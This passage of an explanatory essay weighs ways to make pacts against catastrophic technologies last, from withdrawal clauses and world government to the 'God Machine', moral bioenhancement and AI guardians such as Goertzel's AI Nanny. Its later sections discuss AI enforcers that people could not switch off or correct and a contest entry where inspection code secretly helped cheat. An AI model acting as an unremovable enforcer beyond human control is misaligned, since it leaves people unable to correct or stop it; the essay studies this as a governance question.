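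Ulysses also knew that the song would cloud his judgement, but the governments that sign a pact cannot know this about their successors. A future government that wants to leave may have forgotten why the danger was serious, or it may have learned that it wasn't. Any pact binding enough to stop the first government from leaving would also stop the second.

It is unclear what would hold a later government to the pact. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, asks why a popular president would obey constitutional limits on a war that he and most of the country thought vital. Lawyers usually answer that courts and other institutions would stop him. The article objects that this does not explain why the institutions should be any harder to override than the original promise. A permanent inspectorate would have the same weakness. It could make a breach harder to hide, but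 a later government could stop paying for it or refuse to let it in.

### Elections, exits and forgetting

Each change of government tests a pact. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. Suppose that each country in a pact gets a new government every five years, and that each new government has a 99 per cent chance of staying in. With two countries, the pact has a 67 per cent chance of lasting a century without a departure. With nine, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, the chance is 16 per cent. A pact might survive one departure, or the country might return, but few governments are as reliable as this example assumes.

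Most arms treaties allow members to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. Its members made it permanent in 1995, but North Korea could still use its withdrawal clause. Countries that join the 1997 convention on landmines promise "never under any circumstances" to use them. But in 2025 five members that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving, because landmines seemed useful again. They had accepted the ban when an invasion seemed unlikely.

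A pact without an exit might not be stronger. Fewer governments would join it, and one determined to leave could break it. A notice period at least warns the other members, although the warning may come too late. In the earlier example, governments needed five months to agree on a response and carry it out. If the rules let a member get within a month of the forbidden capability before giving three months' notice, the others would have only four months. A better clause would require longer notice, keep inspectors in place throughout, and make the departing member return equipment it had received under the pact.

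Memory of the danger may be harder to preserve than a legal text. Anyone who was 20 when the United States bombed Hiroshima would be 101 in 2026. Ord told Fitch that societies usually find the will to change after they have seen something go badly wrong. With existential risks, he said, people will have to find it "without salient examples from our parents' generation ringing in our ears". A pact that works makes that will harder to find, because each quiet decade makes the danger seem less real. Near misses and smaller disasters can remind people of the danger, but no one would want to rely on them.

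### Will people eventually invent everything they can?

Some people think that a permanent ban on any technology is bound to fail. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls the idea behind this view the "technological completion conjecture". According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Governments can change the order in which technologies are developed by funding one field rather than another. But as instruments and general knowledge improve, a neglected technology becomes easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

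Bostrom notes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continued elsewhere. A permanent pact has to bring about the second outcome.

Cumulative risk supports the conjecture. If somebody has a 1 per cent chance of developing a forbidden technology each year, the chance that it will exist within 500 years is 99 per cent. A ban could last for ever only if that yearly chance kept falling, but general progress tends to raise it. This is also one reason to take the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously.

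The historical evidence is mixed. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews many attempts to restrict technologies. Canada long prohibited margarine to please its dairy industry, and in the 1990s the US government tried to stop the spread of strong encryption, but both technologies are now commonplace. Bans on recreational drugs held back scientific research far more than they held back drug use, and criminals kept inventing new drugs to get around the law.

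Other bans have done better. States agreed in 1977 not to use weather modification as a weapon, and in 1995 not to use lasers designed to blind people. Neither weapon has become common, although some armies have developed lasers that dazzle. Most countries banned human cloning, which few people wanted. Sandberg writes that "none of the bans have been watertight," but concludes that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

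Sandberg's examples of successful bans are at most several decades old, so they cannot show that a ban would last for centuries, and the failures cannot show that every ban must end. He supports the conjecture with old ideas that people later made work, such as Leonardo's flying machine with a rotating screw, but people are less likely to remember the ideas that came to nothing.

Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, gives a better example of costly restraint in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would probably help their economies. Competition has not yet forced them to stop. Assadi's explanation is that technology now changes so fast that rivals have little time to drive out less competitive practices, and that people are rich enough to afford some inefficiency. But he warns that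 this freedom may be temporary. Early farmers were worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, yet farming spread because it supported larger populations, which could take more land. A country that gave up a useful technology for a thousand years could lose out in the same way to countries outside the pact.

Even universal membership might not be enough if a small group could carry out a dangerous project. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish points out in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction* that the people most likely to go ahead with one are those who underestimate the danger. If ten well-meaning laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a project safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

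A permanent ban seems plausible for a technology that needs a huge industrial plant, but much less plausible for one that needs only a small laboratory. Even a ban that eventually fails may be useful because it delays the technology. Ladish thinks past restraint has "bought us time", and Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability without ever using it. If people develop defences during the delay, a less demanding pact against using the technology can replace the pact against inventing it.

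### A pact that cannot be changed

A permanent pact would also preserve any mistakes in it. If scientists had never lifted their 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, they might have prevented much useful medicine. By 1982, for example, diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

In the past, competition tended to correct such mistakes. Bostrom notes in a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, that when one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade and contact for more than two centuries, then gave way after American warships arrived in 1853. Bostrom worries that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, would have no outside competitor to correct its mistakes. A pact that every country kept would have the same problem within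 the area it covered, because no country would be left to show the others what they were missing.

Ord shares part of this concern. He told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and limit humanity's potential in another way, perhaps without anyone noticing. John Adams, later the second American president, expected his new country's institutions to last for thousands of years. If they "set out wrong", he wrote in 1787, they could return to the right path only by accident.

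Some pacts are much easier to revise than others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises only the five nuclear states of 1967, and each of the five can block an amendment. Members of the Montreal Protocol can use a two-thirds vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers if they can't reach consensus, and the new limits bind even those who voted against them.

A pact on a catastrophic technology could make its rules easy to tighten and slow to relax, for example by requiring two votes ten years apart to relax them. If relaxing the rules would be dangerous and each vote has a 20 per cent chance of passing, the chance that both pass is 4 per cent. If relaxing them would be safe and each vote has an 80 per cent chance of passing, the chance that both pass is 64 per cent, so a harmless technology would remain banned more than a third of the time. The second group of voters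 might well repeat the first group's mistake, in which case the extra vote would provide less protection than this.

The delay is still valuable when wrongly banning a technology is easier to reverse than wrongly allowing it. People can lift an unnecessary ban after losing some years of benefits, but they can't undo a catastrophe. This argument fails if the ban has become impossible to lift, because then neither mistake is reversible. Members who see no lawful way to change a bad rule also have more reason to leave the pact or cheat. Some power to revise the pact may therefore help it last, even though every revision is another chance to weaken it.

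## Would an all-powerful enforcer solve the problem?

Every new government can weaken a pact or leave it. A world government could prevent that, and Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell both argued for one after the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1945 Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union create a world government and give it all their military strength. He admitted that he feared its tyranny, but he feared another war more.

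Einstein and Russell did not think a ban on nuclear weapons would be enough. In a manifesto they signed with other scientists in 1955, they argued that even if states kept a ban in peacetime, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, because a side that didn't would lose. They concluded that states had to give up war itself and some of their sovereignty.

Russell wanted a single government to hold all military force. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) lists three other conditions Russell thought necessary: enough economic equality to remove envy, low birth rates everywhere, and room for individual initiative. He expected world government to make the others possible. That order may be difficult, because people would be much more willing to share a government if they already felt secure and fairly treated.

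### Moloch and the singleton

In his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extends this reasoning to almost everything people value. He calls competition that nobody controls Moloch, after a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He imagines rats on an island with plenty of food, some of which make art. Once the population outgrows the food supply, rats that give up art to look for food leave more surviving young. Eventually no rat makes art, although none of them decided to abolish it. Countries face a similar problem with their armies. If every country halved its army, all would be richer and about as safe as before, but a country that did this alone might invite an invasion.

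Alexander thinks four things have limited the damage so far: spare resources, physical limits on exploitation, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken all of these except coordination. An employer who can replace workers with robots, for example, no longer has to offer conditions that workers will accept. He concludes that humanity needs a "gardener", a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is too powerful for anyone to compete with.

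Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are even slightly less selfish. The experiments on self-policing groups support this where people can see and punish one another. But the rats' trap does not depend on selfishness, because a rat that shared its food would still leave fewer young than its rivals.

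Bostrom's singleton is a more general version of the gardener. Bostrom (2005) says in *What is a Singleton?* that it must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code whose followers favoured one another, if so many people adopted it that everyone else gained by joining. Such a code would be a self-enforcing agreement, so a good argument for a singleton is not necessarily an argument for a supreme ruler.

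Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races and stop one state from using a technological lead to harm everyone else. He thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. But Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, which is a reason to doubt this prediction.

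### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined an enforcer that nobody could resist, a computer that monitors every person's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds. When someone is about to choose murder, torture or rape, or has just done so, the God Machine changes that person's mind or makes them forget the whole thing, without their noticing. It does not intervene in lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because interfering with freedom is itself bad and can be justified only by preventing something worse. Savulescu and Persson defend the idea against the philosopher John Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016).

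The machine does nothing to people who never come close to a serious crime. Persson and Savulescu argue that these people still act freely and deserve credit for behaving well, because they act for the same reasons as they would without it. They are like someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing the door is locked. Harris replies that this person is not free to leave. Both claims can be true, since the person stays by choice but has lost an option. A would-be murderer loses more, because the machine overrides a choice he was making.

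Ordinary law forbids murder but leaves people free to commit it. Harris thinks this freedom matters. He writes in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, not merely doing none. Savulescu and Persson answer, in a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of this freedom. That seems right for an act that could kill millions. Few people would defend leaving a terrorist free to release a plague just so that he could choose not to.

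The surveillance is harder to accept. Persson and Savulescu point out that billions of people are comfortable with a God who knows all their thoughts, and suggest that people may have no right to privacy. But believers trust God to be good. Persson and Savulescu reply that a God who allows children to be tortured may not deserve that trust. Even if they are right about God, their reply doesn't give anyone a reason to trust a computer.

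The God Machine would also leave some dangers in place. It would stop someone who wanted to destroy a city, but not billions of drivers who each added a little to a climate disaster. Reading a physicist's mind would not reveal an error in a safety calculation that she sincerely believed. Persson and Savulescu say that the machine might also block unintentional terrible acts, but to do that it would have to predict the results of new technologies better than the experts did.

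Someone would also have to decide what counts as gravely immoral. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing innocent people without their consent, would be permanently banned, and others permanently allowed. The machine would stop members of the assembly from changing these permanent rules. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit by saying that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933. In fact, his party never won a majority in a free election, and the president appointed him chancellor. Elected assemblies can make terrible decisions, but so can the people who write permanent rules.

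### Making people better

Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the God Machine in the foreseeable future. They instead recommend moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs or other biomedical methods to strengthen motives such as sympathy. The two ideas differ because the machine could block someone's immoral actions without changing their motives, as *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out.

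People often know what they ought to do but don't care enough to do it. Persson and Savulescu think more sympathy would help, provided people still felt it in response to good reasons. They suspect sympathy has a partly biological basis, citing evidence that women in general have more of it than men. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, is sceptical of attempts to target moral emotions and argues that the only reliable methods are upbringing, education and improvements to thinking in general. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, adds that alcohol and ecstasy could count as making people more moral by the standards of some enhancement advocates.

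Harris also worries about freedom, but the effect on freedom depends on the treatment. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* distinguishes a drug that creates a powerful urge to give to charity from one that reduces the temptation to act against one's own moral judgement. The second might make people more able to do what they really want.

Even a very effective treatment would leave much of the danger from destructive individuals. In the earlier example with 10,000 destructive people, curing 99 per cent of them would only halve the chance of disaster, because the remaining 100 might still be enough to cause one. The people who most need the treatment would be the least likely to volunteer. Savulescu and Persson originally said that effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, which would require something powerful enough to impose it on everyone.

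Better motives could do more for pacts between governments. Leaders who cared more about foreigners would find cheating them less satisfying, which could turn some prisoner's dilemmas into assurance games. But these leaders would still need to know that their rivals had changed too.

### A guardian that does not age

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine guardian with a more limited purpose. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would control surveillance systems and robots around the world. It would block the development of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until people understood them better. Its goals would discourage it from rapidly improving itself or doing things a large majority of people would oppose. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

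This time limit makes the AI Nanny better suited to a dangerous transition than to a permanent threat. But its builders would first have to create a very powerful AI that reliably kept the goals they gave it, which is much of the problem the delay was meant to give them time to solve.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that institutions run by advanced AI could keep the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Drawing on their work, Assadi explains that human institutions struggle to do this because people die and their successors often disagree with them. Written instructions get lost, and no text captures everything its writer meant. AI systems need not die, and they could preserve a very detailed record of their original goals. If one drifted from those goals, the others could reset it.

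Suppose a guardian keeps 21 copies of its goals, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. Every year, the guardian repairs the corrupted copies to match the majority. The chance that most copies fail in the same year is about 3 in 100 quadrillion, so the chance of losing the goals over a trillion years would be about 1 in 30,000. However, the copies protect only against independent errors. If they all contained the same mistake about what humans wanted, the repairs would preserve it.

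### Building the enforcer

A world government, like Hobbes's sovereign, could come only from conquest or from an agreement made before there was a government to enforce it. Assadi thinks a mixture of the two is most likely.

States could create an enforcer voluntarily by gradually giving existing institutions the power to use force. These institutions now rely mostly on weaker incentives, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's help with civilian nuclear power. States would eventually have to surrender their most important weapons, and each would worry that another had kept some back. In 1947 four leading Soviet scientists told Einstein that world government would be a cover for capitalist domination. The United States was then the only nuclear power, so they had some reason to worry about who would run it.

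The best reply is that states would have to take this risk only once. A pact with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has slightly less than an even chance of lasting 35 years. Over any longer period, an attempt to create a permanent enforcer would be the better bet if it had an even chance of success. But this comparison makes two very generous assumptions, that a failed attempt would do no harm and that the enforcer would be benign.

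Creating the enforcer by conquest could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. In the late 1940s, Russell wanted the West to press the Soviet Union into joining an international authority, even at the risk of war. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* warns that states expecting a global takeover might attack first.

A country might become strong enough to make resistance pointless. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent, and says that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 to 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure seems too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76 per cent. Assadi acknowledges that even 95 per cent might not be enough if the remaining countries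 had nuclear weapons.

Rivals could also build a machine together to enforce an agreement, an idea that Assadi credits to Bostrom and Shulman. They would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with it. A 2015 programming contest showed how difficult tampering can be to detect. Entrants had to write code for a nuclear inspection device that would look honest to expert judges but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program altered how much data the device compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A better programming language might have prevented that trick, but the software for a world enforcer would be far more complicated.

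### Restraining the enforcer

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that a worldwide dictatorship could last much longer than any national one. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, while the Soviet and Chinese systems softened after new leaders took over. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. It could also let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. In a passage quoted by Assadi, Caplan says that such a regime could follow the rule "Avoid all change." He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

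An enforcer would also avoid the problem of succession if its leaders never aged, or if it were run by machines whose goals never changed. The same technologies would help a benevolent enforcer last, but citizens could not replace it if they had misjudged it.

Good intentions at the start would offer only limited protection. Foresight Institute points out that the more powerful an office is, the harder people will compete for it, and many of them will have bad motives. Criminals could also threaten or blackmail honest officials. The economist Robin Hanson worries that a world government's self-destructive choices could destroy civilisation, since no independent country would survive to take its place.

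Alexander's essay suggests that an absolute monarch might escape these pressures because he has already won every competition. But real monarchs need generals, tax collectors and guards, any of whom may support a rival. This dependence distorts monarchs' decisions, but it also limits what they can do, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Foresight Institute fears that robots would remove this protection. An AI enforcer could be more independent than any king, which would make it harder to corrupt but also much harder to stop if it went wrong.

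### Constitutions without a guardian

Some political scientists doubt that a human enforcer can stand outside society. Russell Hardin argued that a constitution is more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on than a contract. Nobody above society enforces it. People follow it because they expect others to, and because changing it would require many of them to act together.

Barry Weingast's 1997 article "The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law" explains how such expectations can restrain a ruler. In an example with made-up numbers, two groups each have 8, and the ruler takes 3 from each. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in.

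| | The other group resists | The other group submits |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | 7 | 4 |
| Submit | 5 | 5 |

This is an assurance game, and a group should resist if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to do the same. A clever ruler would therefore rob only one group. The other group would then keep its 8 by doing nothing and get only 7 by helping. It has a reason to help only if it expects the same help when the ruler robs it. A written constitution makes this cooperation easier, because everyone knows in advance which acts call for resistance.

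If Hardin and Weingast are right, a world government would rest on the same kind of agreement as a pact. Its soldiers and citizens would obey it, and resist its abuses, only if they expected enough others to do so. This weakens the claim that states need a supreme power because agreements are worthless without one. It also means a world government could restrain its own rulers without another government above it.

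However, the argument for a country applies only partly to the world. If there were ten regions instead of two, with the same payoffs, and resistance could succeed only if all of them joined, each would have to be about 89 per cent reliable. They would also have to agree on what counted as an abuse, despite having different languages, news media and political traditions. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 have had a life expectancy of about 19 years. A country can usually survive the collapse of its constitution and write another, but humanity might not survive a lapse in its control of the most dangerous weapons.

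Citizens can also usually see that a ruler has cancelled an election, but a breach in a hidden laboratory might go unnoticed until it was too late. And a self-enforcing arrangement can be terrible. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it for fear of the others.

### Would humanity be binding itself?

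By Hardin and Weingast's reasoning, a world government run by people would be a way for humanity to bind itself, because the government would stop working if enough people withdrew their support. An AI enforcer that people could switch off would be similar. Whoever controlled the switch would be the real supreme power, and states would need a pact about when to use the switch.

If nobody could switch the machine off, it would be an external enforcer, even if everyone alive had agreed to build it. The builders would have bound themselves, as Ulysses did, but his crew untied him once the danger had passed. People born later would live under a power they had never accepted and could not remove. They would be safer from one another but completely dependent on their ancestors' choices.

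### Spreading power around

Assadi thinks humanity has alternatives to both a supreme ruler and uncontrolled competition. His main concern is an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government might prevent this, but so might strong cooperation between independent states, or a lasting advantage for defence over attack. If defence were strong enough, a society could ignore its competitors without being conquered. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could do this as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

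Assadi argues that competition will almost certainly shape the future if there is no world government, no strong cooperation and no strong defence. The probability of such an evolutionary future is therefore at least the probability that all three are absent. If someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 70 per cent chance of no strong cooperation in that case, and a 70 per cent chance of no strong defence if both are missing, that probability is about 34 per cent. Assadi does not endorse any particular figures, but he wants to show that dismissing the danger requires being very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. He suggests that promoting cooperation may be more promising than promoting world government, which risks global tyranny.

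Sundaram also rejects the choice between strict control from above and leaving science alone. She accepts that markets cannot manage the risk of extinction, since no insurer would be left to pay out. But scientists' training, professional standards and sense of responsibility also affect which technologies they develop. Even the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, Russell and Einstein's best-known legacy, are decentralised into national groups. These influences help when scientists want to avoid a disaster, but they offer little protection against a scientist who wants to cause one.

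Foresight Institute proposes defending against such people with decentralised "multipolar active shields". Many independent systems would watch for dangerous uses of biotechnology, nanotechnology and robots, and robotic defences would stop an attack. The systems would also watch one another, and if one started to abuse its power, the rest would combine against it. With five equally strong systems, a rogue would face four opponents, though three that secretly worked together could defeat the other two.

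To protect privacy, the shields would encrypt what they observed and reveal it only when they detected an attack, based on signs everyone had agreed on beforehand. A bomb-sniffing dog similarly reacts to explosives without revealing what else is in a suitcase. But a shield could leak private information without the others noticing, and people could feed false evidence to its sensors. Detecting a dangerous germ might also require monitoring at the scale of molecules, perhaps even inside people's homes.

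Setting up the shields could be as dangerous as setting up a world government. Every country would want the shields to start at the same time, because the first to deploy a working one might be able to disarm the rest. Fear of this could provoke an attack. Foresight Institute admits that it has "no simple answer" and that a shield could turn out to be a permanent military takeover.

Some defences avoid this problem because they cannot be used to attack or control anyone. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and better protective masks would make an engineered disease less dangerous, and a country could adopt them without waiting for its rivals. They would do much less against a nuclear first strike or a superintelligent machine, so states would still need some agreement about those.
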